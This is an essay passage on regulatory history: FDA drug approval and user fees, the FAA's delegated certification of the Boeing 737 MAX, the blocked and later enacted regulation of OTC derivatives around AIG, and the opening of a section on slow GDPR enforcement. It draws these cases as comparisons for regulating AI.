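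Selling a new drug without approval was now illegal in itself, so the FDA didn't have to prove that the drug had hurt anyone. This made violations easier to detect, and detection is the weakest part of most enforcement. In 1937 inspectors had to trace bottles through thousands of sales slips and then find something wrong with the label. Now they only had to show that a drug was on sale without approval. A company can hardly hide a medicine it promotes to doctors across the country, and if caught, it can lose the whole market instead of paying a fine. But the system still relies on honest data, because the company runs the tests.

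Approval also made new drugs much more expensive to develop. Seidman quotes figures from the drug company Parke-Davis, whose applications grew from 27 pages for a form of epinephrine in 1938 to 430 for another drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Patients who might benefit from a drug have to wait while the company gathers this evidence. A spokesman for the American Medical Association warned that keeping a valuable drug off the market during long trials could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Such deaths are hard to count, because nobody can say which patients an unavailable drug would have saved.

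### Peltzman's estimate and the drug lag

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a single formula that nobody has marketed before. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to work out how much of the fall the amendments caused and whether they left patients better off.

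Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was about 25 a year lower, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

To judge whether the missing drugs would have been worthless, Peltzman looked at how doctors had prescribed new drugs before 1962. He concluded that they had wasted little money on useless ones. If false claims had been misleading doctors, he reasoned, they would have abandoned many new drugs after a few years' experience. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 averaged 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories after both one year and four.

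Peltzman estimated the benefits lost through reduced innovation at $300–400 million a year, and the cost of weaker price competition at another $50 million. On pessimistic assumptions, patients saved $100–150 million by not buying ineffective drugs, but he reduced this estimate by more than half because demand for such drugs fell over time anyway. The net loss was comparable to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year.

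Some of Peltzman's own evidence was less favourable to this conclusion. When he classified drugs using the American Medical Association's evaluations, 16 of 80 from 1960–62 were ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He discounted the difference, partly because it was not quite statistically significant. The estimate also leaves out safety, which he addressed in separate work by weighing occasional disasters like thalidomide against delays to major advances. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative.

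Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made a more basic objection in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Peltzman, they argued, had blamed regulation for every lost drug that his equation could not explain, though there were other possible causes. The FDA first said that the number of important new drugs had not fallen, and later that researchers were running out of opportunities. Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and that riskier new drugs would have declined even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

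Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to separate these explanations. British companies faced the same scientific problems and the same fear of another thalidomide, but did not have to formally prove efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Assuming the American decline would otherwise have matched the British one, they estimated that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, accounting for over a third of the total increase. They considered this estimate conservative because British firms also developed drugs for the American market and so bore some of the cost of its rules.

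The FDA's first defence was also weak. Most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline, as did at least one of the agency's own earlier rankings. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971 and found the United States considerably behind, a gap that became known as the drug lag. There is fairly strong evidence that the amendments slowed innovation, but weaker evidence that they left patients worse off overall, because that also depends on how many disasters the law prevented.

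### User fees

Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. Grabowski and colleagues' rough data suggest that the FDA took about seven months to approve a new drug in 1962 and 27 months after 1967. In 1992 the average was still over 29 months, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Also in 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency charge companies fees to hire more staff. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines.

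The Chamber, a business federation that wants Congress to renew the programme, says the median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. It also says about 70% of new medicines now get their first approval in the United States, up from 30% in 1992. More staff may not explain all the improvement. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* finds that since 1992 more than one in ten approvals have relied on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure that researchers expect to predict benefit to patients.

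Drug company fees paid for 7% of the drug review programme in 1993 and 78% in 2024, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). Critics worry that the agency has come to depend on the companies it regulates. The American Action Forum also mentions the risk that reviewers will deliberate less carefully under deadline. The trade association BIO (2026) answers that the fees add to public funding and do not change any safety standard.

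The details of the scheme support both sides. A company pays its application fee on submission, and a statutory formula sets the total the FDA aims to collect, so approving one more drug brings the agency little or no extra money. But the programme expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry before each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. The FDA could lose most of its budget for drug review if the programme were not renewed, so it has a reason to keep the industry reasonably satisfied. Even so, a late review is less dangerous than it was under the 1938 Act, because the drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

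### The four dates

| | 1938 Act: evidence of safety | 1962 amendments: efficacy and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk publicly known | By the 1930s | 1959, when the Senate hearings began |
| Rule proposed | 1933 | 1961 |
| Rule binding | 1938 | 1962 |
| First enforced | With the first applications | With the next applications, but much later for older drugs |

For new drugs, almost all of the delay was in getting a law through Congress. Once a law passed, the FDA could apply it to the next company that wanted to sell a new drug. Drugs already on the market were harder to regulate. The 1962 amendments required the FDA to check the effectiveness of every drug it had cleared for safety since 1938, and experts were still reviewing those drugs when Peltzman published his study in 1973.

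Approval suited medicines unusually well. A drug is a discrete product with a fixed formula, so the pill a patient takes is essentially the one the company tested. Its label makes a specific, measurable claim, such as that it lowers blood pressure. The clinical trial gave companies and the FDA an accepted way to test such claims before millions of people took the drug, by comparing patients who received it with similar patients who did not. The method was far from perfect. A statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that none of the tests he had examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards. A trial can also miss harms that are rare or that its designers didn't think to look for.

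## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX: testing by the manufacturer's own staff

An American aircraft maker, like a drug company, needs a federal agency's approval before it can sell a new product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives this approval, and it lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Flying in the United States became very safe under this system, and some people would like to copy it for AI. But the FAA also used it to approve the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

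### How the government came to certify aircraft

The aviation industry asked for regulation. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, industry leaders believed that the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential unless the government improved safety standards. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, issue airworthiness certificates and investigate accidents, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020).

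On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. American air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but according to the FAA little had changed to reduce the risk of such collisions. Two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for an independent aviation agency on 21 May 1958, and Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act three months later, on 23 August, whereas the drug law of 1938 had taken five years.

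The Act divided federal powers over aviation between two independent agencies, the FAA and the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Board investigated accidents until 1967, when the National Transportation Safety Board took over. Investigators who had approved an aircraft themselves would have a reason to overlook a flaw in it.

The FAA approves aircraft designs through type certification. It sets design standards, and the manufacturer has to show through inspections and tests that a new aircraft meets them. If the FAA agrees, it issues a type certificate, which it later relies on to approve production and each individual aircraft. After the sale, the FAA can still order airlines to repair an aircraft, or it can ground every aircraft of that type. A grounding order is easy to enforce because an airliner is even harder to hide than a medicine.

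A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft can apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one. The MAX was the twelfth variant of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967, and it did not have to meet every newer standard. For example, newly certified airliners commonly have a system that helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. Boeing argued that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

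### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing had been planning a completely new aircraft, and in January 2011 the head of its commercial division told employees he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. That spring, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes, and by August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

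Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines time and money. Under a contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut the price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the FAA's decision could cost Boeing almost $400 million on this contract alone. The MAX's chief project engineer called avoiding simulator training a "design objective". The FAA eventually accepted a computer-based course that took about two hours.

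The committee found that pressure over costs and deadlines had undermined safety. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room and cut 2,000 hours from one set of electronics tests. They turned down an engineer's request for an extra airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, testified that he told the 737's general manager the military would halt production over safety problems like those he was seeing. The manager allegedly replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

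### How Boeing understated the risk of MCAS

The MAX's engines were too large for the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed the aircraft's aerodynamics, and Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors but MCAS relied on only one, so one faulty sensor could force the aircraft into a dive.

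Boeing had evidence of the danger in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator test and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

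In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a component failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign but later told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had been so slow to respond.

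Some FAA staff did know about the change. According to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, a 2021 settlement with Boeing, two of the company's technical pilots deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. Other Boeing employees told the FAA staff judging whether the aircraft was airworthy that MCAS now had a larger role. Poor communication between FAA offices, which the committee also criticised, therefore contributed to the failure.

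### Delegated certification

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff determine on its behalf whether an aircraft complies with the rules. The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years and set up the present scheme in 2005. Each approved company runs a unit of its own employees, whom the FAA called authorized representatives when it certified the MAX. Those at Boeing work for the company but are supposed to act for the FAA.

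The FAA meant to delegate low-risk and well-understood items and to stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to supervise about 1,500 Boeing representatives.

The FAA can divide the work this way only if it knows which items are new or critical. It depended on Boeing for that knowledge, and Boeing presented MCAS as a minor addition. The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail itself until after the first crash.

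Boeing's representatives could have corrected the FAA's understanding of MCAS, but one agreed to the 2013 plan to play it down. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised similar concerns after a test flight. Colleagues discounted the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. The committee acknowledged that not all such omissions broke the rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure".

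The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on rudder cables for the MAX and lightning protection for the 787 Dreamliner. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff in 2020, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns would go unaddressed, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much. The committee blamed regulatory capture.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The findings about MCAS rest largely on Boeing's own emails and test records, and Boeing later admitted misleading the FAA. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to prove, because a manager can also overrule an expert for good reasons.

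### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

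China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and Canada on 13 March. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, was one of the last regulators to ground it. It did so later on 13 March, after saying repeatedly that it did not have the data to justify a grounding.

The American grounding lasted until November 2020. Boeing made MCAS less powerful and connected it to both sensors, as Fortune (2025) reports. It also began recommending simulator training. An FAA review drafted between the crashes had found that Boeing complied with the regulations. Because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice, the committee considered the regulations themselves inadequate.

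Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept delegation but required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that could change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. It also required the FAA to approve each new representative and barred companies from interfering with the representatives' work. After two years, new airliners would need a modern system for ranking warnings. When that deadline arrived, Congress exempted the two versions of the MAX still awaiting approval, in return for other safety improvements.

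### What Boeing paid

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, and in return the Justice Department deferred a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Most of the money was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines, minus what Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than 10% of the total (Michigan Public, 2021).

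That figure was also Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain does not deter a company that has any chance of escaping it, and Boeing's deception might never have been discovered if the aircraft had not crashed. The Justice Department explained in a later plea agreement that the legal maximum was twice the gain. Even a fine of that size would deter a profit-seeking company only if the chance of detection was above 50%.

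By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion, about 78 times the criminal penalty of $243.6 million. A company that cared only about profit would risk losing that much to save $243.6 million only if it thought the chance of disaster was below about 1.3%. Boeing's managers probably never made such a calculation, since the engineer who approved the redesign did not know about its most dangerous features. Penalties can't deter people from taking a risk they don't know about, although they may encourage a company to look for such risks.

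The 2021 agreement did not include an independent monitor. Prosecutors reasoned that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. In January 2024, days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. That May, prosecutors said that Boeing had violated the agreement, according to Fortune (2024).

Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and work under an independent monitor for three years. According to CFO Dive, a conviction would probably have forced Boeing to seek waivers to keep working for the Department of Defense. A judge rejected the deal in December 2024, and in May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing had to pay the second $243.6 million, which brought the criminal penalty to the legal maximum.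 American Machinist (2025) reports that it also had to provide $444.5 million for the victims' families and $445 million for compliance, safety and quality.

The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, though he disagreed with the decision (Wicho, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, 2025). Private lawsuits continued. In July 2026 an appeals court ended the class action status of a shareholder suit over Boeing's safety claims (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes another family preparing to ask a federal jury for damages.

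### The case for delegation

The industry's safety record is a strong argument for keeping delegation. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018 American airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. Manufacturers were doing much of the certification work at the time. In 2018, four of them approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

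But these figures do not include the MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines abroad. Weaker certification would also be slow to affect them, because airliners stay in service for decades and many of those flying in 2018 were old designs. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under the present scheme, and regulators grounded both, the 787 in 2013 after battery fires. However, the committee examined only Boeing's use of delegation, so its findings may not apply to other manufacturers.

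The other main argument for delegation is that a regulator cannot match a manufacturer's knowledge of its own product. Aircraft have become so complex that aviation authorities around the world delegate some certification work. Without delegation, the FAA would need to replace Boeing's 1,500 representatives, and many qualified people already work for manufacturers.

Even so, the regulator needs enough experts of its own to check what the company tells it. An international panel that reviewed the MAX's certification doubted that the FAA's 24 engineers were enough. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to rely more on audits after certification. They warned that many unsafe aircraft could enter service before anyone found the flaw, and wanted FAA engineers to remain a "second set of eyes".

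### The four dates

| | 1958 Act: an independent safety agency | 737 MAX: failures in delegated certification |
|---|---|---|
| Risk publicly known | June 1956, at the latest | November 2011 for weak oversight of delegation; after October 2018 for MCAS |
| Rule proposed | May 1958 | 2020 |
| Rule binding | August 1958 | December 2020 |
| First enforced | From the end of 1958, when the FAA began work | March 2019 (grounding) and January 2021 (criminal settlement), both under older laws |

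In 2011, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce the rules on delegation. Congress tightened those rules nine years later. The FAA did not need a new law to ground the 737 MAX. It already had that power when the Lion Air flight crashed, and it used it 135 days later, after the second crash.

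## Financial derivatives, 1998 to 2010: a rule blocked and then passed after a crisis

The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX but was slow to use it. In the case of financial derivatives, Congress took away an American regulator's authority over most of the market in 2000, two years after the regulator had asked whether this fast-growing market needed stricter rules. In 2008, losses on derivatives helped push AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, to the edge of bankruptcy. Congress then passed much tougher rules than anyone had proposed in 1998.

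### Swaps and sellers who cannot pay

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate. *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (Born, 1998) gave the example of a business that has borrowed at a variable rate and fears that rates will rise. Through a swap, it can pay another party a fixed rate and receive the variable rate in return. It could get similar protection by trading on an exchange, where a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and covers the loss if either defaults. The parties to an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative negotiate it privately. They can tailor the terms, but each risks that the other will not pay.

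In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller promises to cover the loss if a bond or other debt defaults. Suppose a company with $50 million sells protection on $1 billion of mortgage bonds for $2 million a year. In good years the premium is almost pure profit. If a tenth of the bonds become worthless, the company owes $100 million but can pay only half, and the buyers, who thought they were safe, lose the rest. The seller may fail even sooner if the contract requires it to hand over collateral when the bonds' market price falls. If the price fell 8%, it would have to hand over $80 million at once, even if no bond had defaulted.

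### Born's questions

Until the early 1990s, American law required most derivatives to trade on exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 1993 the CFTC exempted many privately negotiated swaps from most of its rules, though not from its bans on fraud and manipulation. Several large losses soon became public, including that of Orange County, California, which went bankrupt after speculating in derivatives. Its dealer, Merrill Lynch, later paid $400 million to settle the county's claims. In 1994 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, warned that the sudden failure of one large dealer could endanger the whole financial system. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which later investigated the financial crisis for Congress, lawmakers held hearings, but legislation failed amid intense lobbying by dealers and opposition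 from Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve.

On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, asked the public in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) whether the 1993 exemptions still suited the market, and whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records or report their trades. The document did not propose a rule, and any new restriction would apply only to contracts made later. Industry figures put the notional value of outstanding contracts, the amount used to calculate payments, at $28.7 trillion. Notional value greatly overstates what the parties could lose. The contracts' market value was probably about $860 billion.

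The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), expressed "grave concerns" in a joint statement. In June they asked Congress to bar the CFTC from making new rules on swaps while a group of agencies studied the market.

### Legal certainty and the fear of London

Their main argument was about legal certainty. Trading futures off an exchange was illegal without an exemption, but the law had never defined a futures contract. Hawke, a Treasury under secretary, argued that the CFTC could claim authority over swaps only by treating many of them as futures. But the CFTC had no power to exempt futures based on certain securities, so swaps on those securities might be illegal. Anyone who had lost money on one could then ask a court to cancel it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures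 Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, an adverse ruling might have voided trillions of dollars in contracts.

This problem was real, and Hawke traced it to a 1974 law. But Congress could have solved it by declaring swaps enforceable while still letting a regulator require reports and capital.

Officials also feared that business would move abroad. Deputy Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers said in *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry* that dealers were beginning to shift business overseas. A software company had reportedly chosen Britain because American regulation seemed unstable. He cited the Eurodollar market of the 1960s, a foreign market in dollar deposits, as evidence that chance differences in regulation could have lasting effects. He added that most parties to swaps were sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves, so advocates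 of more regulation should have to prove it was needed. The SEC likewise warned in *Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market and Hybrid Instruments* (1998) that regulation could stifle innovation or push it offshore.

Born answered that the request for comment had not changed the legal status of any contract. Her staff had seen no disruption, and a week earlier officials from the three opposing agencies had been unable to give Congress any evidence of it. Summers called his examples anecdotal. Born also suspected that the agencies wanted the CFTC's authority over swaps, because their officials had testified that the three agencies should divide it among themselves. The SEC denied that this was its motive. Securities firms sided with the three agencies, and the firms' trade association, SIA (1998), told the CFTC that the commission had no jurisdiction to decide whether to regulate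 swaps as futures.

Greenspan did not think derivatives were safe in all conditions. Born quoted him as saying that nobody would know how vulnerable the system was "until we have it really tested", and that this would eventually happen. By Rinehart's argument, such uncertainty is a reason to wait only if the government learns in the meantime. The CFTC was trying to learn, but its opponents were asking Congress to limit how it could act on what it learned.

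### Long-Term Capital Management and the 2000 Act

In September 1998 a hedge fund called Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It held OTC derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital, according to Born's *Deregulation* (2011). Neither regulators nor the fund's main trading partners had known the size of its position. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that the fund's failure would endanger the financial system, and persuaded 14 of those trading partners to put $3.6 billion into it. A few weeks later Congress imposed a six-month moratorium on new CFTC rules for swaps, according to POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*.

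Both sides could find support in this episode. Private firms had paid for the rescue, as supporters of self-regulation would have hoped. But the authorities had discovered the danger very late, and they might have learned of it sooner under the kind of reporting requirements Born had asked about.

Born left the CFTC in 1999. That November the agencies, now in agreement, recommended broad deregulation, and Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. The Act removed most financial derivatives from the CFTC's authority if both parties were financial institutions, businesses with assets over $10 million or other "eligible" participants. The SEC could still pursue fraud in swaps based on securities, but these contracts had little other federal oversight.

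The Act also preempted state laws on gaming and on bucket shops, which took bets on market prices without buying anything. Because the buyer of a credit default swap need not own the debt, the swap can be a bet, and a state court might otherwise have refused to enforce it. Congress had already preempted these laws in 1992 for swaps that the CFTC exempted, but at that time the CFTC could attach conditions to the exemption. In 2000 Congress removed both federal and state control. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that state regulators could not regulate AIG's swaps even though they resembled insurance. Preemption, which is also at issue in the dispute over state AI laws, leaves a gap when no federal rule replaces the state ones.

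### AIG

The OTC market grew more than sevenfold, or about 30% a year, between the end of 2000 and June 2008, when it peaked at a notional $672.6 trillion, according to the Bank for International Settlements. But the market was expanding quickly well before the Act. The contracts in the industry survey that Born cited had grown by about 45% a year from the end of 1994 to mid-1997. The growth of credit default swaps is a better argument against the Act. Summers later told the inquiry, in testimony that Kalyana (2011) quotes, that these swaps had increased a hundredfold between 2000 and 2008.

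AIG sold credit default swaps on $79 billion of risky mortgage securities, mostly through a unit in London. It set aside no capital to cover the swaps because its managers believed they would never have to pay. By 2005 some executives were worried, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), but AIG completed another 37 deals between September 2005 and July 2006. In July 2007 the investment bank Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion in collateral because the swaps had lost value. By September 2008 AIG could no longer meet such demands. The Federal Reserve approved an $85 billion emergency loan on 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The government assistance available to AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion.

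AIG's managers described the mortgage securities as "money good", meaning they would eventually pay out even if their price fell temporarily. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, followed the securities until October 2014 and found that some had permanently lost part of their principal.

They also found that swaps were only part of AIG's trouble. AIG lost $99.3 billion in 2008, including $28.6 billion from credit default swaps and about $21 billion from securities lending. In the lending business, AIG lent out bonds belonging to its life insurance companies, took cash as collateral and invested most of it in assets that depended on house prices and mortgages. When the borrowers grew nervous, they returned the bonds and asked for their cash. AIG had to pay out $5.2 billion on 15 September 2008 alone. The 2000 Act had not deregulated this business, and state regulators supervised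 the life insurers involved.

### How far the 2000 Act was to blame

In 2011 the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". They held that derivatives had contributed to the crisis in three ways. Credit default swaps reassured investors and so encouraged them to buy risky mortgage securities. Swaps also let people place many bets on the same securities, which multiplied the losses when house prices fell. And nobody knew which firms would suffer if a large seller such as AIG failed, which made the panic worse. But the majority also found that regulators had ample power in many areas and did not use it. The Federal Reserve, for example, could have set stricter mortgage standards.

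Four of the ten commissioners dissented. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, listed ten essential causes, which did not include the deregulation of derivatives. They pointed out that banks had also failed in Britain, Germany, Iceland and other countries, some of which regulated banks more strictly than the United States did. They also argued that derivatives unrelated to credit had not meaningfully contributed to the crisis. Peter Wallison, who dissented separately, blamed government housing policy.

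Hennessey and his colleagues also observed that every loss on a bet about mortgage securities is somebody else's gain. But the winner gains only if the loser can pay, and AIG could not. They accepted that officials had rescued AIG for fear that its default on its swaps would bring down other firms, and they blamed its failure partly on ineffective regulation. The two sides therefore disagreed much less about AIG than about the crisis as a whole.

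Without the 2000 Act, the CFTC might still have done nothing. Its 1993 exemption would have stayed in force, and Born had not proposed a replacement. But a rule adopted soon after 1998 could have covered most of AIG's mortgage swaps, since the company was still selling them in 2005. If the rule had required sellers to post collateral worth 5% of the amount they insured, for example, AIG would have needed almost $4 billion in advance for its $79 billion of swaps, and would probably have sold fewer. The Act therefore probably increased AIG's losses, but it did not cause the housing bubble, and AIG's securities lending alone might have left it needing help.

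AIG's losses also weaken the argument about business moving to London, because they show that a country can still bear the risks of a business that moves abroad. AIG ran its swap business from London even after Congress had deregulated swaps in the United States, and American taxpayers still had to rescue the company.

### The 2010 rules

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, less than two years after the rescue. The Act provided for central clearing of standardised swaps, reporting of trades to databases that regulators can inspect, and collateral on swaps that do not go through a clearing house. A clearing house demands more collateral as a position loses value. The seller in the earlier example would have to post more collateral as soon as the bonds began to lose value, and could not keep adding promises without posting more.

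Congress left the details to regulators and gave them about a year to write most of the rules. The CFTC listed 30 areas in which it needed to write rules, according to GlobalCapital's *CFTC Details Areas Of OTC Rule-Making*. The first clearing requirement took effect for the largest traders in March 2013. Regulators phased in margin rules for uncleared swaps from September 2016 to September 2022.

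### The four dates

| | OTC derivatives |
|---|---|
| Risk publicly known | 1994, when the General Accounting Office warned Congress |
| Rule proposed | 1994 in Congress, without success; the CFTC only asked questions in 1998 |
| Rule binding | July 2010 (statute); March 2013 (first clearing requirement) |
| First enforced | By September 2015, when the CFTC fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million for reporting failures |

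Sixteen years passed between the warning and the statute. Lobbying seems to have mattered most at the beginning, when dealers helped defeat the 1994 bills, but it probably mattered in 1998 too. Rubin told the inquiry that he had personally agreed with Born's views but that the industry's opposition was insurmountable. This account is convenient for him because he had publicly opposed her, but Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* also repeats a story that Summers telephoned Born to say he had 13 bankers in his office. The financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis, though this covered every subject and most of the spending came after the 2000 Act.

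The clearest reason for the 1998 defeat is that the regulators disagreed. Three of them told Congress that the fourth, the CFTC, was wrong, and the chairman of the House Banking Committee said that those three had more market expertise, according to InvestmentNews. In 1999 the agencies agreed to deregulate, and the resulting Act kept the CFTC out of the market for almost ten years. Lobbying and a sincere belief in self-regulation both helped to produce that agreement, but the evidence does not show which counted for more.

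Real uncertainty explains less of the delay before 2010. Doubts about whether swaps were enforceable justified a new law, but not one that left almost nobody in charge of regulating them. The danger of credit default swaps was harder to foresee because they were still a small part of the market in the 1990s. After 2010 the difficulty was mainly technical. Regulators had to decide which swaps a clearing house could safely handle and how much collateral each kind required.

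## Personal data in Europe: a strict law, slowly enforced

With derivatives, most of the delay came before Congress passed a law. Europe has had a strict law on personal data in force since May 2018, yet some complaints from that year are still open. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations collect, use and transfer information about identifiable people. An authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is more. (The EU's AI Act also ties its largest fines to turnover.)

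For the hypothetical company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $2 billion. That would deter it from a breach worth $83 million even if its chance of paying the full fine were only about 5%. The fines are therefore large enough in principle, but imposing and collecting them has taken too long.

### The one-stop-shop

The GDPR has a "one-stop-shop" rule so that a company operating throughout the EU does not face a separate investigation in every country. The authority of the country where the company has its European base leads the case. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned. If they object and cannot agree with the lead authority, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote. The other authorities cannot intervene until they receive the draft decision, according to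 *5 years*, a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) (Ryan, 2023).

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, partly because of its low corporate tax. The Irish Data Protection Commission therefore leads most of the cases that matter to Europeans' use of the internet, though not those against Amazon, which is based in Luxembourg. Having a single lead regulator spares companies a lot of duplicated work, but one slow regulator can delay enforcement for the whole EU. Companies can also choose their regulator, to some extent, by choosing where to put their head office.

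In an early case, the French regulator acted alone and moved quickly, fining Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after receiving the complaints. It could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about the data involved.

### Meta's transfers to the United States

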